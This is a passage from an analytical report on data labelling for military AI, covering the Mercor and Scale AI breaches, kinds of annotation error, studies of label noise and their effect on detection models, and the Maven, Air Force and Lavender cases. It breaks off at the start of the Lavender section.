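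Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. Contractors on its projects couldn't log hours, and their managers didn't tell them exactly why. OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. At least seven class-action lawsuits had been filed by late April, according to Bindley (2026) in *USA*, an extract from the Wall Street Journal. Mercor disputes their claims.

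Meta later ended the relationship altogether, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. But Mercor said in a June statement that all "frontier labs" had increased their work with the company. Both claims can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. In July, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fortune that every "Magnificent Seven" technology company except Tesla was a customer. That group includes Meta, so it is unclear how complete the break was.

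The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's business. Fortune reported that its revenue was running at $2 billion a year by June, up from $1 billion the previous year. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was discussing an investment at twice its October 2025 valuation. Its reported US government contract dates from July, so the thieves could not have taken data from that work, but it suggests that a serious breach doesn't necessarily put off government buyers.

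### What stricter security would have stopped

An isolated network, with no internet connection, would have prevented most of the harm in both cases. Scale's staff could not have created a public link on such a network. At Mercor, the altered software could not have sent passwords out, and the attackers could not have logged in from outside. Isolation has limits, though, because staff still have to bring in software updates. The altered versions of LiteLLM were available for only 40 minutes, so a firm that waited a week before importing updates would almost certainly have avoided them, but other malicious software might go unnoticed for months. Malicious software designed to change labels rather than steal passwords wouldn't need an internet connection.

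Isolated networks are normal for classified work. Networks for controlled unclassified information can connect to the internet, so an attack like the one on Mercor is a more realistic threat there. Firms also tend to keep job applications, identity documents and payroll records on their ordinary systems, even when they isolate the customer's data. An isolated labelling network would not have protected the interview videos and passports that the thieves claimed to have.

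A separate, guarded facility would have done much less. It keeps strangers away from the screens and would stop annotators from renting out their accounts, because the firm can see who is doing the work. But Mercor's intruder came in over the network, and Scale's documents would have been just as public if the people writing them had worked in such a facility. A facility might have helped Scale indirectly, because staff who all have company computers and accounts don't need open links, which are mostly a convenience for a large and changing group of contractors.

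Limiting what each annotator sees protects data from annotators, but neither leak began with an annotator. Scale could have split its manuals so that each contractor received only the pages for one type of task. Each open document would then have revealed less, but anyone who collected 85 of them could still have pieced together much of the material. At Mercor, limiting task views would have made little difference because the intruder downloaded data directly from the company's systems.

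According to Mercor, the most useful protection was that many customers kept the work on their own platforms, so their data wasn't on Mercor's systems. A military customer could do the same by having annotators log in to a government system, but it would need to watch for copies. TechInformed reports that Mercor's projects can also use Slack, Airtable and Notion, where people may discuss details that the customer's platform protects. The lawsuits against Mercor allege that the breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers. A firm that takes screenshots to catch cheating ends up with its own copies of the customer's images, even if the originals never leave the customer's platform.

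## How honest labelling goes wrong

Even honest annotators produce wrong labels. They overlook small objects, misread vague rules, get tired, or rush because of how they are paid. When researchers relabelled four well-known public datasets in 2026, they found that the original annotators had often missed objects but rarely misnamed them. Misnaming is a bigger problem in satellite and aerial images.

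### The four kinds of error

*Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) divides labelling errors in object detection into missing labels, extra labels, inaccurate bounding boxes and wrong classes. Very similar errors occur when people label signals and transcripts.

| Error | Image | Radio or radar signal | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A truck with no box | A burst of pulses that nobody marked | A dropped word or sentence |
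| Extra | A shed labelled as a truck | Noise or an echo marked as a transmission | A word that nobody said |
| Badly placed | A box that cuts off half the truck | The wrong start time or frequency range | The right words at the wrong moment |
| Wrong class | A bus labelled as a truck | The wrong type of radar | "Fifteen" written for "fifty" |

A small error can matter a great deal. For example, a transcriber who drops the word "not" from an order reverses its meaning.

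Some mistakes also fit more than one category. If a box barely touches the truck it was meant for, a checker could count either one badly placed box or two errors, a missing truck and an extra label. Researchers settle this by choosing how much two boxes must overlap to count as the same object, so their totals for each kind of error depend partly on that choice.

### Four public datasets, labelled again

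Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these exercises in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They paid a crowdsourcing firm in India for 5,000 hours of work on four datasets that researchers use to train and compare models: COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday photographs, and KITTI and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes.

The team split the work into three simple tasks. First, three annotators in turn searched each image for one class of object, such as cars, and put a dot on every example, including doubtful ones. Each could see the earlier dots and had to add any that were missing. Next, two annotators drew and corrected a box around each dotted object. Finally, at least 11 people chose its class. Experts also looked for missing objects and removed duplicates. The new labels included an object only if more than half of the votes were for the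 same class.

Experts then counted every visible object in 600 images from each dataset, or 500 for Cityscapes, to measure how many each set of labels had missed.

| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Change | Objects missed before | Objects missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
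| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Missing objects were the most common error in all four datasets. In COCO, the team counted 16,219 missing objects, 7,736 badly placed boxes and 254 wrong classes. Wrong classes ranged from 0.1 per cent of the original labels in Cityscapes to 2.6 per cent in KITTI. In a separate check of 200 original labels from each dataset, an expert found between one and six class names that were certainly wrong.

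Extra labels were rare too. The researchers reviewed the original boxes that had no counterpart in the new labels and rejected those that didn't belong in the dataset. The rejected boxes made up about 3 per cent of COCO's original labels and well under 1 per cent of KITTI's and Pascal VOC's. But most of the boxes they reviewed were valid, so the new annotators had missed objects that the old ones had found. They missed 2,037 in COCO alone, even though the new process put more than a dozen people on each object.

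### How much of the increase is real error

The original annotators had deliberately left out some of the "missing" objects. KITTI has "don't care" regions, usually crowded or distant parts of the scene, where annotators did not have to label anything. Penquitt and colleagues labelled those regions anyway. Excluding them from the comparison cut the number of missing objects from 22,710 to 6,650, or from 57 to 17 per cent of the original label count. That is still a lot, but most of the headline figure of 60 per cent comes from labelling regions that the original rules exempted.

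In COCO, annotators could draw one box around a crowd of people or a pile of fruit. The new annotators had to mark every item, so labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039 and labelled books from 1,161 to 3,218. The extra carrot labels do little to help a model that has to find people in a street.

The two results for COCO are also inconsistent. If the old labels missed 13.1 per cent of objects and the new ones 6.1 per cent, the number of labels should have risen by about 8 per cent, but it rose by 40. The experts counted about eight objects per image in their sample, whereas the new labels average about ten. The experts probably didn't count every book on a shelf, so the missed-object rate is likely to be the better guide to how incomplete COCO was.

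Two other checks of KITTI found many errors. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected 97 images by hand, adding 430 boxes and removing 41, which raised the total from 566 to 955. Nearly all the added boxes were for cars. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) checked only pedestrians and found missing or inaccurate labels amounting to 18 per cent.

These are all photographs of everyday things, taken from roughly human height. Military annotators often work with overhead images in which objects are only a few pixels across, or with radar images that don't resemble photographs.

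### Satellite, aerial and radar images

Several smaller efforts to relabel overhead images are consistent with Penquitt and colleagues' findings, though none matches their work in scale and method. *Scale-Aware Relay and Scale-Adaptive Loss for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2025) gives a total of 700,621 labels on 28,036 images for AI-TOD, a dataset of tiny objects in aerial images. *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026) gives 752,745 labels, about 7 per cent more, for an upgraded version with the same number of images.

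*FGAA-FPN* (2026) reports that the aerial dataset DOTA grew much more, from 188,282 labels to 403,318 on the same images. This was mainly due to another change of rules. According to *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021), the first version left out objects smaller than 10 pixels, and the second added them, along with one new class, container cranes. A model trained on the first version would have learned from images with more than 200,000 unmarked objects, even though the annotators had followed their instructions.

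The ship dataset *VesselBench-800K* (2026) draws on DOTA and other collections of optical and radar images. Its makers had to relabel some of the older images because small or tightly packed vessels had no labels. They found tiny vessels, wakes and cluttered harbours the hardest to label.

The case closest to a military task involves landmines. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) checked a public dataset of 33,771 low-altitude images of dummy mines, frame by frame. They found all four kinds of error and inconsistent rules for partly hidden mines. In the images from the United States, the class numbers for the two types of mine were swapped, so the file would have been wrong even if an annotator had identified every mine correctly.

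The xView satellite dataset, made partly by NGA, also contains errors, despite three layers of review. *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery* (2018) describes many xView objects as "mislabeled or simply missed by labelers". *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019) used test images from xView that included only two examples of the general class "railway vehicle". Both were mislabelled, because the vehicles were recognisable as specific types that had their own classes, so a model that named them correctly would have scored zero on them. These examples do not establish an overall error rate.

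Annotators seem to choose the wrong class much more often when they have to make a fine judgement from a coarse image. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali et al., 2026) studied 74,128 labels of building damage after hurricanes and other disasters. The buildings were already outlined, so the annotators, nearly all school students, only had to choose a damage level. One reviewer then checked each label, and a committee made the final decision.

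The committee changed 25 per cent of the students' original labels on images from crewed aircraft, at 15 centimetres per pixel, and 37 per cent on satellite images, at 30 centimetres per pixel. A single review reduced disagreement, but the committee still changed 7 per cent of the reviewed labels on drone images, 14 per cent on aircraft images and 21 per cent on satellite images.

The committee could also be wrong, so these rates measure disagreement, not proven error. Professional analysts would probably do better than schoolchildren. But judging whether a roof has minor or major damage is more like telling two models of launcher apart than recognising a car, and the satellite images had about the same resolution as xView's. So the low rate of wrong classes in street scenes is a poor guide to the rate in military work.

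### Why annotators make mistakes

Small size is the best-documented reason labellers miss objects. About 80 per cent of the objects missing from COCO, and 95 per cent of those missing from KITTI, were less than 40 pixels tall. In overhead images almost everything is that small. The average object in the upgraded AI-TOD is 12.7 pixels across, and the largest is no more than 64. Labellers also miss objects that are partly hidden, and military equipment is often hidden on purpose. Many of the cars missing from KITTI were partly blocked by other vehicles or cut off by the edge of the image.

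A vague labelling guide produces errors that careful work can't prevent. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) notes that xView has a class for vehicle lots, but annotators didn't always use it for vehicles in car parks. If the guide doesn't specify whether to draw one box around the car park or a separate box around each car, two careful annotators can label the same image differently. Penquitt and colleagues couldn't find explicit labelling rules for COCO or KITTI and had to work them out from the existing labels.

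Lack of expertise mostly affects class names. Anyone can see a vehicle on a road, but few people can tell which radar it carries. Sometimes expertise doesn't help, because the image doesn't show enough detail to identify the object. *WUTDet* (2026), a dataset for avoiding collisions at sea, uses the single label "ship", partly because small ships couldn't be reliably told apart.

Outside information can fill some of these gaps. *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) matched ships in radar images with the identification signals ships broadcast. Even so, only 5,422 of the 10,127 ships in the dataset are labelled with a specific type. Warships and smugglers often switch those signals off, so the method works worst for the ships a navy most wants to identify.

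Fatigue is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is thin. In *Smooth bounding box for object detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) blame it for badly placed boxes and base their correction method on that idea, but they assume the link without measuring it. The workload certainly could tire people. The busiest image in the upgraded AI-TOD has 2,667 objects. At the speeds Penquitt and colleagues recorded, roughly 6 to 12 seconds per box, drawing all the boxes would take between five and nine hours.

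Paying annotators by the image gives them a reason to stop looking too soon. Suppose a worker earns 20 cents for an image with 40 vehicles. The first 36 take four minutes to find and label, and the last four, hidden under trees, take another four minutes. A worker who skips the last four earns $3 an hour, while one who looks for them earns $1.50. Paying by the box would encourage people to find more vehicles but also to add doubtful ones. Penquitt and colleagues paid by the hour, at €4.50, which removes both incentives but lets people work slowly. This is an argument from incentives, and an experiment could test it by giving the same images to people paid in different ways.

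### Junk submissions at Scale AI

Some workers don't try to label correctly. In 2025 Inc. magazine reported on internal documents from Scale AI's work for Google (summarised in Landymore, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*). A programme called Bulba Experts was supposed to have specialists help train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, many contributors submitted what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and text generated by ChatGPT.

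Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people got paid because Scale couldn't catch them all. Some of those it caught came back using software that disguised their location. A former manager said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients asked for, and that Scale had once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. In internal guidance, Scale told staff to reject or remove people from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, and to run entries through a tool that tries to detect AI-written text.

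Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Scale could have had these safeguards and still received a large amount of spam. The disagreement is about how much spam reached Google, and neither Inc.'s sources nor Scale gave a figure.

The work was mostly writing and reasoning for a chatbot, where it may take an expert to recognise a bad answer. Junk is easier to spot in images, because a box around an empty field is obviously wrong. An annotator who boxes only the ten easiest vehicles in every tile would be harder to catch, since each box is correct. Scale's defence annotators in St. Louis work on site, so they couldn't easily return under another name, but they could still do careless work.

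### When software proposes the labels

In software-assisted labelling, a model makes the first attempt and a person corrects it. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of vehicles in traffic-camera images, is an example. Volunteers received images that already had boxes and class names. They checked these, tightened the boxes, added boxes for missed vehicles and deleted false detections. On average, about five people worked on each image.

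This can save a lot of time, but people tend to agree with an answer already in front of them. Penquitt and colleagues measured this tendency. In their main task, annotators saw a proposed class first and could accept it with one click. For comparison, 11 other people labelled 1,000 random objects from each dataset, and from each group of classes in COCO, without seeing a proposal. The table gives the average share of votes for the proposed class.

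| Objects | Without a proposal | With a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| COCO kitchen items | 73% | 90% |
| COCO accessories, such as bags | 77% | 91% |
| Pascal VOC | 85% | 92% |
| Cityscapes | 83% | 89% |
| KITTI | 89% | 87% |

The bias was strong for kitchen items, where a cup can look much like a bowl, and absent for the cars and pedestrians in KITTI. A statistical correction reduced the gap for kitchen items from 17 percentage points to 7. The bias may also affect labels for military vehicles that differ only in small details, but the study did not include them.

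The proposals came from other annotators rather than a model, and people might trust software more or less than they trust a colleague. The comparison task also mixed the classes so that people couldn't fall into a rhythm, which may account for part of the difference. That task took about twice as long, which helps explain why firms use proposals despite the bias.

Proposals may also make people search less for objects that have no box. In the Cityscapes training images, Penquitt and colleagues' annotators saw the old boxes and only had to add what was missing, which raised the number of bicycles by 39 per cent. They labelled the validation images from scratch, which raised the number by 59 per cent. This is only weak evidence because the two sets contain different scenes.

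A wrong proposal does most damage when the model makes it repeatedly. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 fuel trucks, 50 of them with sand-coloured tanks. Annotators working without software mislabel 5 per cent of the trucks at random, including two or three of the sand-coloured ones. A model is then used to propose labels for the annotators to review. It labels the ordinary trucks correctly but calls every sand-coloured one a cargo truck, and the annotators accept 40 of those 50 wrong proposals. Total errors fall from 50 to 40, so overall accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent. But 80 per cent of the sand-coloured trucks are now mislabelled, and a model trained on these labels will probably learn to make the same mistake consistently.

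Voting corrects random errors but not repeated ones. If three people label each truck independently and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If each instead has an 80 per cent chance of accepting the same wrong label proposed by a model, the majority will be wrong about 90 per cent of the time. Firms often retrain that model on the accepted labels, which can reinforce the mistake.

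How often this happens depends on how good the proposals are. Tests of detection models on overhead images give a rough idea, and the models do much worse in unfamiliar places. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 versions of such models on mine images from Italy. In similar scenes, the best one scored 0.908 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. In the American images, the best score was 0.799, and that model found only 67.5 per cent of the mines. If it were proposing labels, annotators would have to find the other third themselves. They also cite an earlier mine detector whose accuracy fell from 99.3 per cent to 71.5 per cent at a new site.

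The main argument for labelling with software is consistency. People get tired, change their standards over time and interpret the guide in their own ways, while a model applies the same rule to every tile, which improves the labels only if the rule is right. The original landmine dataset had inconsistent labels from one video frame to the next, which software could largely prevent by carrying a box forward as the camera moves.

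Annotators may get much of the software's benefit without the bias if they label first and the software then points out where its labels differ. They still have to search the image and form their own view, so the software's repeated mistakes don't become the default answer. This saves less time than starting with the software's proposals.

### Seekr and the 95 per cent figure

Enabled Intelligence, which holds NGA's Sequoia contract, is now automating part of its work. On 27 August 2026 it announced that the AI company Seekr would become a subcontractor on its national security programmes, including some for NGA. In July, *Seekr & Enabled Intelligence tie up on AI data scrutiny* (Lagonsin, 2026) had reported a commercial partnership between the two companies. Seekr is to build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, for labelling and quality checks.

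Seekr's *Explainability Starts at the Label* (2026) sums up the arrangement as "agents advise, analysts decide". The agents assess the quality of labels and send people the ambiguous cases first. They also record the data and criteria behind each decision, so a reviewer can later see why an object got its label. Seekr concedes that general-purpose automatic labelling does badly on rare objects, which it says matter most in intelligence work. It argues that agents built for one task and one type of data will do better, but gives no test results.

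The companies also don't make clear how much of the work people will still do. In the announcement, which Edwards reported, Seekr's president, Rob Clark, said the agents would enable "high levels of automation across annotation and model building". Analysts could still have the final say, but they may spend most of their time on cases the agents have marked as doubtful. In the example of the sand-coloured trucks, the model might be confident but wrong, and then no one would check. It also matters whether analysts see an agent's answer before or after making their own judgement, and Seekr doesn't specify which.

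The companies promise that automation will not lower Enabled Intelligence's accuracy, which they put at 95 per cent. Seekr calls this a "standard" that Enabled Intelligence holds, which would make it a target or a minimum, but Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence partners with Seekr on NGA, other IC contracts* presents it as a result, "industry-leading 95% labeling accuracy". None of these accounts defines what the 95 per cent measures.

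Suppose a tile contains 100 vehicles, and annotators draw 80 boxes, of which 76 are well placed and have the right class. Accuracy is 95 per cent if it means precision and 76 per cent if it means recall. Precision does not count missed objects, which were the most common error in all four of the public datasets, and recall does not count extra labels.

Whether 95 per cent is good also depends on the task. If the figure refers only to class names, it would be worse than the four public datasets achieved on street scenes and household objects. It would be excellent for damaged buildings in satellite images, where the committee changed more than a third of the first labels. The figure also depends on who decides which labels are correct. A firm that checks annotators against its own supervisors may get a higher figure than one that uses independent analysts, especially if the supervisors wrote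 the labelling guide.

An average can also hide complete failure on a rare class. If a dataset has 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them missile launchers, annotators could call every launcher a truck and still be right 98 per cent of the time. Seekr notes that with automatic labelling, too, overall accuracy can look fine while the class that matters gets worse. Enabled Intelligence would have to give its customers separate figures for each class to rule this out for its own labels, and it may already do so in private.

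## What wrong labels do to targeting and intelligence models

A model can learn the right rule even if some of its labels are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 fuel trucks, suppose annotators label 50 of them, or 5 per cent, as cargo trucks. If the 50 are scattered at random, each looks much like many correctly labelled trucks, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones by about 19 to 1. The same error rate does more harm if the 50 are the trucks with sand-coloured tanks, because no correctly labelled fuel trucks share that feature and the model learns to classify trucks that have it as cargo trucks.

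Researchers call scattered errors random and repeated ones systematic. A vague labelling guide can cause systematic errors, and so can equipment. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) deals with drones that carry both an ordinary camera and a thermal one. The two images don't line up exactly, so every label box drawn on one is slightly out of place on the other.

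Adding more data doesn't correct a systematic error if the new data contains the same error. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which is about datasets compiled from scientific papers, notes that once a systematic error is in the majority, no purely statistical method can tell it from the truth. Detecting it then requires outside knowledge, such as the physics involved or a record of where each value came from.

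Random labelling errors can be very common without ruining a model. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in a set of handwritten digits. Their model still read more than 90 per cent of the test digits correctly, though training with so many errors required a larger dataset.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, given unlimited data, certain networks can overcome evenly spread errors if the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit is 90 per cent. Below that limit, the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of object. If 60 per cent of labels are wrong, 40 per cent of trucks are still labelled "truck", and each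 of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 7 per cent.

Real projects have limited data, and their labelling errors are rarely spread evenly. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that much of the research treats label errors as purely random, although some items are harder to label than others and some annotators are less reliable. Most of the experiments below add random errors to good labels, so they may understate the harm from real annotators' mistakes.

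### Experiments on drones and overhead images

*Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (Koksal, Ince and Alatan, 2020) tested how several kinds of labelling error affect a detector that finds small drones in thermal video. The Turkish defence company ASELSAN funded the work. The researchers changed only the training labels and trained the detector afresh for each kind of error. They then adjusted its confidence threshold, the score above which it reports a drone, so that every version gave 2.4 false alarms a minute.

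| Errors added to the training labels | Share of drones found |
|---|---|
| None | 97.5% |
| 25% of boxes missing, scattered | 97.2% |
| 25% of boxes missing, in runs of consecutive frames | 90.8% |
| 50% of boxes missing, in runs | 56.0% |
| Extra boxes at random places in 25% of frames | 94.1% |
| Extra boxes at random places in 50% of frames | 92.2% |
| Boxes shifted, typically by 1–2 pixels | 92.4% |
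| Boxes shifted, typically by about 10% of the drone's size | 87.8% |

Removing a quarter of the boxes barely affected performance when the missing boxes were scattered, but lowered it by nearly seven percentage points when they came from runs of consecutive frames. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if one frame loses its box, the model can still learn from the next. A run of missing boxes may include the only views of a drone in a certain position. The equivalent in satellite imagery would be annotators missing every truck under netting, rather than the same number of trucks scattered across the images.

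Missing and shifted boxes also made the detector less confident, while extra boxes made it more confident. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the most badly shifted boxes found only 29.9 per cent of the drones. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised that to 87.8 per cent. Users can therefore recover some of the lost performance without retraining, but they need correctly labelled test data to choose the threshold.

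*Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* reports a similar experiment on objects only a few pixels across. Removing labels at random, or adding false ones, lowered the detector's score by less than two points even at an error rate of 60 per cent. Labelling objects as the wrong class lowered the score much more, and inaccurate boxes nearly halved it at an error level of 30 per cent.

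The percentages aren't directly comparable, though. With 60 per cent of labels missing, 40 per cent of objects still had a correct label. For the 30 per cent figure for inaccurate boxes, the researchers moved and resized every box by up to 30 per cent of its width and height, so hardly any accurate ones were left. Tighter boxes also score higher, but an analyst who only needs to know that a truck is there may not care if the box is four pixels off.

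More recent work on overhead images shows that models can perform better when trained on fewer but more accurate labels. In *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing*, Nogueira, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 small satellite images with accurate outlines of buildings. They corrupted the outlines in seven ways, such as shrinking, rotating or deleting them, and trained models to find the buildings. One model scored 84.9 out of 100 with clean labels and 78.3 with corrupted ones. It scored 82.1 when trained on clean labels for only a quarter of the images. Training on just the better half of the corrupted labels raised the score from 78.3 to 81.0.

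The damage from wrong labels also depends on the model. *Partial Weakly-Supervised Oriented Object Detection* (2025) reports that 30 per cent label noise in DOTA, a dataset of aerial images, cut one detector's score by 12.6 per cent and a more robust detector's by 7.6 per cent.

Bernhard and Schubert (2022), in *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations*, studied real labelling errors. They matched aerial images of Edmonton, Canada, to a public list of the city's trees, which left many bounding boxes in the wrong place and many trees without a box. A method that corrected the labels during training improved the detection score by 37.1 per cent.

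### Radar images and radio signals

The closest public experiment to military target recognition uses radar images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers and a bulldozer. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed some training labels to random classes and, in a separate test, swapped labels between similar vehicles, such as the T-62 and T-72 tanks. They compared ordinary training with their own method, which detects labels that are unusually hard for the model to fit and replaces them with the model's predictions.

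| Wrong training labels | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, noise-resistant method |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 86.4% | 99.1% |
| 40%, random | 77.9% | 98.1% |
| 20%, swapped with a similar vehicle | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| 40%, swapped with a similar vehicle | 76.9% | 90.7% |

With ordinary training, swaps between similar vehicles were not consistently worse than random errors, and at a 20 per cent label error rate they did less harm. Most T-72s still had the right label, so the model could learn the difference. But the noise-resistant method did much worse with swaps. At a 40 per cent error rate, it was wrong 9.3 per cent of the time after swaps and 1.9 per cent after random errors, probably because a T-72 labelled as a T-62 doesn't stand out as a mistake. Swaps are also more realistic than random errors, because annotators are more likely to confuse two tanks than a tank and a bulldozer.

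Even random labelling errors can sharply reduce a model's accuracy in identifying radio transmitters. In *SEI-SHIELD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell apart 16 transmitters of the same type by tiny flaws in their hardware. Ordinary training reached 99.7 per cent accuracy with clean labels, but only 78.3 per cent when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong at random. A model with enough capacity can memorise individual wrong labels instead of learning the general rule, and the differences between these transmitters are very faint.

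The exact size of that fall is uncertain, because the researchers ran each test with a single random starting point and some results are erratic. For example, accuracy was higher with 50 per cent wrong labels than with 40. When 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, the researchers' own method and label smoothing each brought accuracy back to 95.5 per cent. Label smoothing is a simple, widely used technique that stops a model from becoming too certain of any single label. The same labels can therefore produce a good or a bad model depending on how engineers train it.

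### When the test labels are wrong too

As the earlier example of vehicles under netting showed, a test can hide a fault in the training labels, and measured recall can then be much higher than true recall. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 real vehicles, but annotators missed the 200 under netting. They missed such vehicles in the training set too, so the model has learned to ignore them. It finds 720 of the 800 labelled vehicles and none of the other 200. Its measured recall is 90 per cent (720 of 800), but its true recall is 72 per cent (720 of 1,000).

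The same test could also lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. Suppose a rival model finds 680 of the labelled vehicles and 150 of the unlabelled ones under netting. Its true recall is 83 per cent, much better than the first model's, but its measured recall is only 85 per cent. The test counts the 150 vehicles the model found under netting as false alarms, so its precision looks poor.

Penquitt and colleagues found such a reversal when they tested models against the old and new labels for KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on the original labels, scored 74.7 out of 100 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. Part of this change comes from regions that annotators had to ignore under KITTI's rules, so the change overstates how bad YOLOv8-L is. In the other three datasets,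 scores changed by less than ten points and the models' ranking mostly stayed the same.

Wrong test labels can also make a good model look worse. The drone videos that Koksal and colleagues used already contained labelling errors, and the researchers corrected the boxes in 66 of 100 videos. A perfect tracker would have scored only 86.4 per cent on those 66 against the original labels. Developers who didn't know about the errors might spend months trying to improve a model that was already more accurate than the test labels.

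### Rare targets

Small changes in a model's performance matter most when targets are rare. Suppose a model scans images of 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are missile launchers. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other 9,950 vehicles that the model wrongly reports as launchers. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Better labels | Worse labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 2% |
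| Launchers found | 45 | 40 |
| False alarms | About 100 | 199 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 31% | 17% |

Even the better model is wrong in about two alerts out of three, because ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers by 199 to one. The model trained on the worse labels is wrong in five out of six. A developer could still truthfully report that this model classifies about 98 per cent of all vehicles correctly.

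Labels for rare classes are vulnerable because even a low error rate on common classes can produce more false examples of a rare class than there are real ones. Suppose a training set contains about 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are launchers. If annotators label every launcher correctly but mistake 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers, their overall accuracy is 99 per cent, but two-thirds of the roughly 150 vehicles labelled as launchers are something else. Experts can correct this by checking every launcher label, which is quick because there are so few.

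A model's performance on rare targets is also hard to test. With only 50 launchers in a test set, a model whose true recall is 90 per cent could easily score from 82 to 98 per cent by chance. A single test could therefore fail to show that a new batch of labels had made the model worse.

### Maven and the Air Force test

A military model can fail even if its training labels are right. The remedy depends on the cause.

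| Cause of failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Annotators labelled launchers as trucks | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Unrepresentative data | Every training image shows a desert | Collect and label images of other places |
| Outdated target record | A barracks has become a school | Update the record |
| Human decision | An officer approves an alert without checking it | Change the procedure or add staff |

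Most of the public figures for Maven's accuracy come from journalists. The host of a 2026 Carnegie Endowment interview said the US government won't tell the public how its main AI systems for war work, or whether they work. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into Maven's first combat trials in the Middle East, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy.

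The most detailed comparison is from a Bloomberg investigation in February 2024, which reported that in tests with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, human analysts identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models had a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan but only 30 per cent in the Philippines. They had learned to find people against dusty yellow ground and then had to find them against thick green jungle. Maven also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

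These figures cover different tasks and define success differently, so they can't show whether Maven has improved. The fall in the Philippines almost certainly came from unrepresentative data. Even if every label on the Afghan images was correct, the model had been trained on too few images of jungle. The difficulty with damaged tanks may be partly a labelling problem, because a labelling guide has to specify whether a tank without a turret still counts as a tank. None of the accounts provides evidence of wrong labels.

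Most of the figures also predate Maven's heaviest known use. Lawfare notes that Maven's software reportedly supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her the system's errors could be controlled, but that she thought this needed continual testing.

The Air Force test is an even clearer case of unrepresentative data. In December 2021 Defense One reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program did well on images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. On data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence in its answers was still about 90 per cent. Simpson attributed the failure to the training data rather than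 the algorithm.

Correct labels would not have fixed this program's problem, because its training data didn't include the view from above. The radar experiments by Fu and colleagues also suggest that unfamiliar conditions can reduce accuracy more than many random label errors do. Their noise-resistant method was 98.1 per cent accurate with 40 per cent of its training labels wrong. In a separate test on versions of two vehicles that were missing from the training set, it was 81.6 per cent accurate, even though fewer of its training labels were wrong. The Air Force found its program's problem because it had correctly labelled data from the second sensor.

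### The training class for Lavender

The reported case that most resembles a labelling error is Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, reported that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The report relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers and other sources.

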